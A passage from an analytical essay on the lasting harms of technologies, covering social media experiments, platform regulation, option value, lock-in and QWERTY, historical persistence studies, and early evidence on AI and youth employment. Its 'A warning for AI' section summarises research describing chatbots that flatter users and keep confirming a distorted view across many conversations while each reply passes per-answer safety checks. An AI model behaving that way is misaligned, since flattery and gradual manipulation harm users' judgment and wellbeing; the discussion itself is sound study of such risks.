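These results are strong evidence about the specific changes tested. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each of eight sets of attitudes. They found that the median user got about half of all content from like-minded sources, but news made up less than 7% of the feed. Changing a small part of what people read late in a bitter campaign was unlikely to change many minds.

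The volunteers were also unusual. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users whom Allcott and colleagues invited, fewer than two in a thousand entered the main sample. People who cannot imagine a month without Facebook would mostly have refused the money, and Facebook may affect them most.

### Why experiments on individuals can miss effects on a society

A person who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it. Their friends repeat what they read there, newspapers report it, and politicians write speeches meant to spread on the platform. People who stay on Facebook are exposed to all this too, so comparing the two groups cannot detect its effect.

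An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose that a person's hostility towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

40 + 2 (if the person uses social media) + 18 × (the share of other people who use it)

In a hypothetical example, hostility scores average 60 when everybody uses social media. Paying one person to quit lowers that person's score to 58, so an experiment finds an effect of 2 points. If everybody quit, the average would fall to 40, with the other 18 points coming from other people quitting. This second effect could really be 18 points, zero or negative, and the 2020 experiments would have produced the same result in each case. The college study avoids part of this problem because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, but it measured mental health, not politics.

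Short experiments can also miss effects that outlast their cause. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to see either posts chosen by the platform's algorithm or the newest posts from accounts they followed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among users who had previously seen the newest posts first, seven weeks of the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

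Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they keep seeing after they switch it off. This is path dependence on a small scale, and it would explain why turning off Facebook's algorithm in 2020 did so little. But the persistence is an inference, because the experiment tested turning the algorithm on and turning it off in different people, and nobody did one and then the other. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the feed without the algorithm. Turning it on or off did not affect how much people disliked the other party.

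### What has become hard to reverse

Network effects make a service more useful to each person as more people join, and harder to leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that offered college students real money. TikTok and Instagram appeared to benefit their users by the standard measure, which assumes everyone else keeps using them. When the researchers also counted the harm of being left out, they found that the platforms made students worse off. To use invented figures, a student might want $50 to be the only one quitting Instagram, but pay $10 to have everybody quit together. The experiments found that active users would prefer a platform not to exist, which comes close to the definition of lock-in.

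This probably ties people to social media in general more than to any one company. MySpace was the largest network in the United States in 2007, but most of its users left within a few years, mainly for Facebook.

Habit and advertising revenue add to the difficulty. Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song found signs of addiction in how people use social media. Most platforms sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. In the X experiment, the algorithm increased users' engagement, which gives the company a reason to keep it regardless of its effect on their opinions.

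### What laws have changed

Germany was the first country to fine platforms for leaving hateful posts online. Its Network Enforcement Act allowed fines of up to €50 million from January 2018. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that tweets about refugees from the previously most toxic users became 19% less toxic. Some of that drop reflects the deletions themselves, because the data did not include tweets that Twitter had deleted. The platforms covered by the law gained about 8% more users, so stricter moderation does not seem to have driven people away.

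After the law took effect, anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for each standard deviation of local exposure to far-right Facebook content. Germany had roughly 2,000 such incidents a year, so 1% is about 20. A comparison with other countries gives a larger estimate of about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds each year. That estimate can include the law's nationwide effects, but also the effects of anything else that changed in Germany at the time. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by one person, which suggests that the law made attacks harder to organize. Attitudes to refugees did not improve. In the model of repair and feedback, the law weakened the feedback without reducing the underlying hostility.

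Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is nearly two for each of the roughly 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15 in Australia. By February, the governments of Denmark, Malaysia, France and Spain had announced age limits of their own.

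The number of closed accounts measures how far the companies complied, but a teenager can open a new account with a false age. If students really are in a collective trap, a ban has an advantage over advice to parents because it removes a child's friends from the platforms at the same time as the child. That will also make the ban hard to evaluate. Researchers could compare Australians just above and just below 16, but these teenagers are often in the same class, and a 16-year-old is also affected when friends lose their accounts.

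The college study offers only indirect support for an age limit of 16, since nearly all the students were older. It suggests that Facebook harmed people who first used it as young adults, so an age limit might postpone that harm rather than prevent it.

### A warning for AI

Li, Jiang and Liu, three computer scientists at Arizona State University, argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) that AI could do similar gradual damage. They take up an idea developed earlier by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, that harms can accumulate without any single disaster. They describe someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the chatbot keeps confirming the same view, and the person finds it harder to consider any other. Every answer would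 pass a safety test that checks them one at a time.

They call the tendency to overlook such harms "trajectory neglect" and give three reasons for it. A gradual change is less noticeable than a catastrophe. Its cause is hard to identify, because loneliness may lead a person to use a chatbot more, and using the chatbot may also make them lonelier. It also takes months to measure. They expect chatbots to influence people more than social media feeds do, because a chatbot can write a new reply to each objection, remember what a person has confided, and use it when advising them on something else.

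The paper by Li and colleagues contains no new data. They cite research showing that approval from others leads people to express more outrage online, and a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which flattering chatbots left people less satisfied with real conversations. They also report a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot people were assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes. Heavier users in that trial fared worse, but they had chosen how much to use the chatbots. Li and colleagues present the stronger influence of chatbots as a hypothesis, along with the suggestion that flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy reinforce one another.

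Its choice of evidence from social media is also weaker than it could have been. It relies mostly on studies of how people respond to posts, and leaves out the study of Facebook's spread across colleges and the experiment on X. These studies come closest to its argument because they found harm or a change of opinion from weeks or months of ordinary use. It also leaves out the 2020 election experiments, which are the best evidence against that argument.

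## Theories and tests of lasting effects, 1974 to 2025

Li and colleagues argue that a technology's harm can build up before anyone can measure it. If so, governments have to decide how fast to let people adopt it without knowing its worst effects. Economists worked out the basic logic of such decisions in the 1970s while studying forests and motorways. They later developed theories of how early events can constrain people who live long afterwards, and tested them on cases including typewriters, bombed cities and medieval massacres.

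### The value of being able to stop

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who decides against the road this year can still build it next year, but cannot get the forest back after building it. Planners who use ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlook this difference because they replace each uncertain outcome with its average. They therefore approve irreversible projects too often, even if they do not mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, similarly concluded that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity.

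Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a technology yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods and has a 20% chance of also causing damage worth 80 in the second.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt for good | 10 + 10 − (0.2 × 80) | 4 |
| Wait until people know whether it is harmful | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Adopt now, with the power to stop before the damage | 10 + (0.8 × 10) | 18 |

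Waiting is worth 8, twice as much as adopting for good. A planner who compared adopting for good only with never adopting would adopt, because the first is worth 4 and the second nothing. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the difference of 4 between waiting and adopting for good as the value of the information that a delay brings. The power to stop is worth even more, and society would gain by paying anything up to 10 for it.

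Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but postponing the cuts allows irreversible warming. Similarly, people who need a new medicine may die if its approval is delayed.

Few researchers have measured option value, so it is unclear how much it matters in practice. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. According to the theoretical paper *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for caution holds more widely than economists had thought, but it can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

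### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extended this reasoning to a whole economy. In the model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to start with a few industries and add others as confidence grows.

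Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance of a disaster, arriving after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times the value of their output. By their formula, the estimated risk falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years.

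In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement makes being stuck with it worse. Faster improvement also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices less.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which they set at 4% a year. A loss that starts at 1 and grows at rate g forever is worth 1/(0.04 − g) today. This value is 71 when g is 2.6% and 500 when g is 3.8%, so the same initial loss counts seven times as much at the higher growth rate. A higher discount rate would narrow the gap. The result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits. Those industries should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

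In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. High-risk industries may also adopt it before low-risk ones. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. A regulator in the model can improve on this by letting low-risk industries adopt freely and making the most dangerous ones wait until a set date, but it would need to know roughly which industries those are.

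### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and argues that some harms appear only when people use a technology in the real world.

This changes the two-period example. A planner who has waited one period without learning anything still faces a 20% chance of 80 in damage, for a benefit of only 10. Adopting then would be worth 10 − 16 = −6, so the planner never adopts, and waiting is worth 0. Adopting permanently is worth 4, so it is now better than waiting. Adopting with the power to stop is still worth 18 if early use reveals the danger in time.

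Gans works out how the chance to learn should change the initial speed of adoption. In this analysis, an optimist expects the benefits to outweigh the harm on average, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| | People can learn in a lab | People learn only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | No change | Faster |
| Adoption is irreversible | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |

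Even when adoption is irreversible, a pessimist may want to try the technology on a limited scale to find out whether the pessimism is justified. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments, along with changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI easier to give up.

Small experiments may not be enough, however. The model in Gans's paper assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the economy using the technology. If the risk starts at 20%, a trial in a tenth of the economy that finds no harm lowers it only to 18%. With a benefit of 10 and possible damage of 80, wider use is worthwhile only once the risk falls to 12.5%, which would take a trial covering 43% of the economy. This assumption is too pessimistic for harms to individuals, which a drug trial can detect in a few thousand people.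 It is more realistic for harms like those of social media, which may depend on how many other people use the platforms.

Project Syndicate's article mentions leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, as harmful inventions that governments eventually banned. The history of CFCs also supports the other side, because the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974, eleven years before other scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But CFCs had by then been in use for more than forty years, and governments did not agree on international limits until 1987.

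Stopping also requires something to switch to. Gans cites research on how early military priorities led nuclear engineers to develop some reactor designs and neglect others that might have been safer or more efficient. He therefore suggests funding several kinds of AI, including ones that few people use, so that an alternative exists if the leading kind proves harmful.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

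Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. This can happen through network effects, which also tie people to social media, or because engineers learn from experience how to improve a design. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how increasing returns can lock an economy into the worse of two technologies.

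An earlier version, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out the model. People choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose that people in the second group value B's own qualities at d more than A's, and that each gains s from every person who has already chosen the same technology. They will choose A if

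s × (A's users − B's users) > d

They therefore switch to A once its lead exceeds d/s, which is 20 if d is 10 and s is 0.5. After that everybody chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead goes up or down by one with each new user, as if decided by a coin toss. If both groups' preferences are equally strong, one technology needs an average of 441 users to get 21 ahead and win. If s doubles to 1, the critical lead falls to 10 and the average wait to 121 users. Stronger benefits from shared use therefore leave less time to notice a mistake.

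The better technology has an advantage but can still lose. If the people who prefer A value it 30 units more than B, and those who prefer B value it only 10 units more than A, it would be better overall for everyone to use A than for everyone to use B. Yet B would win about a quarter of the time because of the order in which people happened to choose.

Intervening also gets more expensive as one technology's lead grows. When technology A is 21 users ahead of B, a subsidy of just over 0.5 persuades the next person who prefers B to choose it, but when A is 100 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 40. Arthur concludes that small subsidies are useless once lock-in has occurred, and that large ones may drive out the leading technology and lock in the other.

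A government can sometimes end lock-in by changing everyone's choice at once. Arthur compares lock-in to drivers on an island settling on one side of the road, after which no driver can safely switch alone. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on a single morning in September 1967, although 83% of voters had opposed the change in a referendum twelve years earlier. The switch worked because one government controlled all the roads. Lock-in is also weaker when additional users stop making a technology more useful. In Arthur's model, two technologies can then share the market indefinitely.

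### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which most people use to type English. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose first typewriters jammed when neighbouring metal typebars collided. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and the gun-maker Remington began producing the machine after 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals offered other layouts. One of these layouts, called Ideal, had a middle row of ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words.

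According to David, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which teachers developed for Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Because it was cheap to change a keyboard but hard to retrain a typist, the main makers of other designs began offering QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905, although newer machines no longer had the jamming problem.

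August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival to the QWERTY layout in the 1930s. David cites US Navy tests from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. Dvorak worked for the Navy during the war as an expert on efficient movement and may have influenced its tests. A government study in 1956 found that retraining on his layout gave typists no advantage over QWERTY typists who received the same extra practice. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse.

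The original layout was also less of an accident than David suggests. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, took an early Remington and counted how often neighbouring typebars would have had to strike one after the other in Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*:

| Layout | Risky letter pairs | How often |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | Once every 860 words |
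| Dvorak | 5,099 | Once every 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | Once every 14 words |

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) conclude from this and from about 600 of the inventors' letters and papers that QWERTY was a clever solution to the problems of its time. This convincingly explains why Sholes chose it, but not why people kept it for more than a century after typebars stopped jamming, so QWERTY can still be an example of path dependence. But if it is about as good as the alternatives, it has done little lasting damage. The BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* points out that most phones and computers now let people switch to Dvorak without persuading anyone else to switch, and hardly anyone does.

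Laboratory experiments have not settled how often people get stuck on a worse technology. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had volunteers choose repeatedly between competing platforms, and gave the worse one a head start. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes their finding that people never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty runs. In *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got the same result, but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs for failing to coordinate. Whether a group escapes a worse platform may therefore depend on details that seem unimportant to an outsider.

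### Cities that recovered from bombing

If early advantages determine where people live and work, a large enough shock should permanently change which cities thrive. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein tested this in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), using the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War. The raids hit 66 cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings, while other cities, such as Kyoto, were barely damaged. The typical bombed city regained its former size relative to other cities within about fifteen years. Even Hiroshima had returned to its prewar growth path by about 1975.

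The United States dropped several times the weight of bombs on Vietnam and its neighbours that it had used in the Second World War, and most of the bombs that hit Vietnam fell on a tenth of its districts. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (2011), Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found that by 2002 the heavily bombed districts were no poorer, no less populated and no less literate than others. They suggest that government spending on reconstruction is part of the reason.

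These cases show harm fading in places rather than in people. Around 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima by the end of 1945, and most of the city's later growth came from births and people moving in. The comparison within Vietnam also leaves out any losses that the whole country shared.

The studies also do not show that lock-in is rare. A bombed city may recover because it has a good harbour, which would have attracted people anyway. But its recovery may also be a result of lock-in, because survivors still own the land, the railway still runs there, and people expect each other to return.

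Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin found a way to separate these explanations in *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012). Many American towns, including Richmond, Virginia, grew up beside rapids, where boatmen had to unload their goods and carry them overland. Railways and canals removed that advantage in the nineteenth century, but the sites are still more densely populated than other places along the same rivers. A city can therefore lose its original purpose without declining. This shows lasting change but not lasting damage, since people might be no better off had the city grown elsewhere.

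### Hatred that lasted six centuries

Beliefs can be harder to change than buildings. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and townspeople burned or drove out whole Jewish communities. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth compared more than 300 towns where Jews had lived both at that time and in the early twentieth century. About seven in ten had attacked their Jewish residents during the plague. Violent attacks on Jews in the 1920s were roughly six times as likely in those towns as in the others. The towns with plague-era attacks also gave the Nazis more votes in 1928 and later deported more of their Jewish residents.

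The link is surprising because most German towns had expelled their Jews by the sixteenth century and had none for generations. Parents and priests may have passed on the hostility, and passion plays and church carvings kept insulting images of Jews in public view. Voigtländer and Voth treat the plague massacres as a sign of how antisemitic each town already was. Their study therefore shows that prejudice lasted, but not that the events of 1348 created it.

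Prejudice did not last everywhere. In towns of the Hanseatic League, which depended on long-distance trade, the plague massacres did not predict antisemitism in the twentieth century. The link was also weaker in cities that had grown quickly through immigration. Merchants who dealt with strangers had a financial reason to tolerate them, and newcomers had not grown up with the local traditions. In the simple model of repair and feedback, trade and migration raised the repair rate. Most of the towns that had massacred their Jews during the plague also had no recorded attack in the 1920s, so a violent past was a poor predictor of later violence.

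### Kelly's criticism and the replies

By 2019 economists had published dozens of studies that linked modern differences between places to events centuries earlier. The economic historian Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of these results could be illusions that arise because neighbouring places resemble each other, as in Zhao's test of distances from Wittenberg.

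In the extreme case where all the towns within a region are identical, data on 300 towns in 12 regions contain only 12 independent observations, a twenty-fifth of the apparent number. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the true margin is five times as wide as the calculated one. A result that looks very strong, at five standard errors from zero, is really only one standard error from zero, and chance alone would produce a result at least that far from zero about a third of the time.

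Kelly tested more than two dozen studies from leading journals by replacing each study's historical variable with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In many cases the noise explained the modern outcome better than the real variable did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly added simple controls for broad geographical patterns to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

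One reply is that the best studies compare places near each other. Voigtländer and Voth had already matched towns that attacked their Jewish residents with nearby towns that did not, and still found a difference, which broad regional patterns cannot easily explain. The same defence works for the studies of coal smoke in English cities and radio in Rwanda, where wind or hills created sharp differences over short distances. It does not work for studies that compare whole countries or distant regions.

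Kelly's controls may also remove real effects. If an empire governed the south of a country for three centuries and left it poorer, the damage will follow a broad geographical pattern, and a researcher who adjusts for the difference between north and south will find no effect. The researcher cannot use any statistical correction to distinguish this case from one in which the south was poorer for another reason, and so needs other evidence, such as records of the south before the empire arrived.

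Econometricians have since made the problem easier to detect. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson showed in 2024 that it resembles a long-familiar problem in economic statistics, where two unrelated series that drift at random over time can appear to be related. They proposed a test for similar drift across a map and a correction that relies more on differences between nearby places. Voth later helped write software that applies their methods. Researchers can now check an old result in an afternoon, but there is no general answer to how many results will hold up.

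### The cases nobody can study

Better statistics cannot correct for how researchers choose their cases. Historians write about printing, steam and radio because these technologies had dramatic consequences. Thousands of other inventions caused a little harm for a few years and gave historians no reason to study them. A list of famous technologies therefore makes serious harm look more common than it is.

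Publication can create a similar bias. If economists test 100 historical events that had no lasting effect, about five will appear to have had one at the usual 5 percent significance level. Those five make more interesting articles than the other 95. Journals do sometimes publish evidence of recovery, as they did with the studies of bombing in Japan and Vietnam, but those were dramatic cases in which recovery was surprising.

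Researchers studying a single event can avoid most of this problem by collecting every case before looking at the outcomes. Voigtländer and Voth included the towns that did not attack their Jewish residents, and Miguel and Roland included the districts that received few bombs. Nobody has done the same for technologies. There are only a handful of general-purpose technologies to compare, and they arrived in societies that differed in almost every other way.

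Society also survived in each of the few cases we have. Suppose a neutral observer watched five societies go through a major technological transition, and none collapsed permanently. If each transition had carried a 45% risk of permanent collapse, the chance of that result would have been 5%. At a 10% risk, it would have been 59%, and at a 1% risk, 95%. Five survivals are therefore evidence against very high risks, but they barely help distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk.

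Survivorship bias puts human historians in a weaker position than this observer, since they could never have recorded a technology that killed everybody. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. The problem is much smaller for wars, genocides and dictatorships, which leave witnesses.

Close calls provide some evidence about the worst risks. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. Historians can count such incidents because people survived them. To calculate a risk from the count, they would also have to estimate how likely Petrov's superiors would have been to launch missiles if he had reported an attack, and no record can show that.

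## The early harms of AI, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Economists can follow AI's effects on employment almost month by month through payroll records, whereas Schneider had to reconstruct what happened to the hand-spinners from parish replies and travel books. They still disagree about whether AI has put many people out of work. There is less evidence on AI's effects on elections, computer security and war.

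### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists call an occupation exposed if AI could speed up many of its tasks. The usual measure counts tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less. Computing jobs are among the most exposed and construction jobs among the least.

The most discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses, but young people in exposed occupations did much worse than everyone else:

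| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, most exposed two-fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other three-fifths | +10% |

Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and basic pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment held steady or grew in those where they mostly use it as an aid.

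The 19% figure overstates how many young people are out of work. Suppose 200 young people would have split evenly between exposed and other jobs, but ten who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead. Employment is then 90 in exposed jobs and 110 in other jobs, a gap of 18%, even though all 200 people are working. Some of this shift probably happened, since total employment in the age group fell by only 2%. But total employment grew in every older age group, so the shift cannot explain the whole gap.

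Unemployment figures also suggest that many graduates found other work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers June to August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. It found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not change the result. However, these figures count graduates as employed even if they hoped to write software and now work in a shop.

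### Whether AI caused the gap

Fortune (2026) reports that critics blamed the gap on higher interest rates, excessive hiring by technology firms during the pandemic, and remote work. The best evidence for interest rates comes from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release and at about the time the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. When they controlled for interest rates, the risk was not significantly different after ChatGPT's release.

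Frank and colleagues' unemployment records miss most new graduates, who have usually not worked long enough to claim benefits. But the researchers also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and these differences also began to appear before ChatGPT was released.

Using hiring records, however, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, that hiring of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their employment in those industries dropped by 12% over the next ten quarters, and interest rates could explain at most a quarter of the drop. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but the lost jobs had not come back. The rate recovered only because hiring was measured against a smaller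 workforce.

The speed of the fall makes AI a less convincing explanation, because few employers could have replaced a junior accountant with a chatbot in early 2023. Employers might still have stopped hiring because they expected better software soon. However, Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who learned more about AI's abilities expected it to automate more work but did not change their hiring plans.

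Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so rates are a poor explanation for the later widening. They also found that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position, relative to others, by November 2022, so the end of a pandemic boom does not fully explain the later fall. But the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

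Remote work may matter more than either. The unemployment rate of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019, according to the New York Fed (2026). *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), from the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, argues that managers avoid hiring beginners because they are hard to train at a distance. It estimates that this explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. If that share applies to the full two-point rise, AI and all other causes account for about 0.7 points. AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the two effects are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for remote work.

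The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* doubts that AI is to blame for rising unemployment among young graduates, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who tend to work in jobs less exposed to AI. But AI could have contributed to that rise too, because graduates who cannot find office work may take jobs that other young people would have had. Handloom weavers who left their trade similarly pushed down pay among the stocking-knitters.

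Young people have been shut out of the same jobs before. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) measured the employment of young workers in the industries now most exposed to AI, relative to older workers and to other industries. This relative employment fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession, 18% around the 2008–2009 recession, and 16% in the recent period. AI cannot have caused the first two declines. Beginners in office jobs may simply be the first to suffer whenever employers become cautious. The recent decline is unusual because older workers in the same industries did not lose jobs as well.

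### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

In Denmark, too, employment of young people fell in exposed occupations, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms that use it most should have cut their hiring most. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports this result from tax records linked to a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. It also found that using a chatbot had not changed workers' average pay or hours by more than 2% in either direction.

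French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since late 2022 firms have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in occupations exposed to AI, but fewer contracts have ended as well. Total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. American findings are mixed. Meng and Chen cite one study in which firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and another in which firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

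The Danish records end in December 2024. At that time, people used chatbots mostly for short tasks, whereas AI agents can now finish many software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Comparisons between firms also miss any effect that all firms share, just as the experiments on individual Facebook users missed effects that all users shared. For example, a bank without an AI system may hire fewer trainees because it plans to buy one next year.

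AI may have destroyed some jobs even though studies find no overall effect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report that from late 2024 to mid-2026 employed Americans spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, which saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would be only about 2% lower. Meng and Chen re-estimated one widely cited comparison of occupations and found that its margin of error was too wide to rule out a fall of that size.

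The most likely explanation is that interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and remote work opened the gap, and that AI has since helped to widen it. Meng and Chen mention an analysis in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for conditions at each firm and found that the fall in young workers' employment became statistically clear only in 2024. That timing fits the spread of AI better than an immediate effect in late 2022.

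The harm was still growing in the latest data, and nobody yet knows how long it will last. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a recession started on about 9% less pay than other graduates and took around ten years to catch up. They caught up partly by moving to better employers once the economy recovered. Today's graduates could do the same if junior jobs return. If those jobs don't return, people who missed their training at 23 will lack the experience for senior posts at 35, and the loss could last for their whole careers. Among telephone operators, by contrast, experienced workers suffered and most young women found other jobs.

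### Labour's share and productivity

American workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). They are on course to receive less than half for the full year, for the first time since records began in 1929. Pay need not have fallen, because labour's share also shrinks when profits grow faster than pay.

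Labour's share of US income began to fall long before generative AI. A Federal Reserve speech quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) put the share at between 60% and 65% from the end of the Second World War until 2001, when it started to fall. A similar measure, which covers businesses outside farming, had fallen to 52.7% by the third quarter of 2026.

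AI may have recently lowered labour's share of income without replacing any workers. When a cloud-computing company buys chips, the chip-maker records the profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. A surge of investment in data centres therefore raises total profits for a time, which lowers labour's share, even if the data centres turn out to be useless.

Productivity is no better a guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in output per hour at 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947. That figure revised the first estimate, published in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

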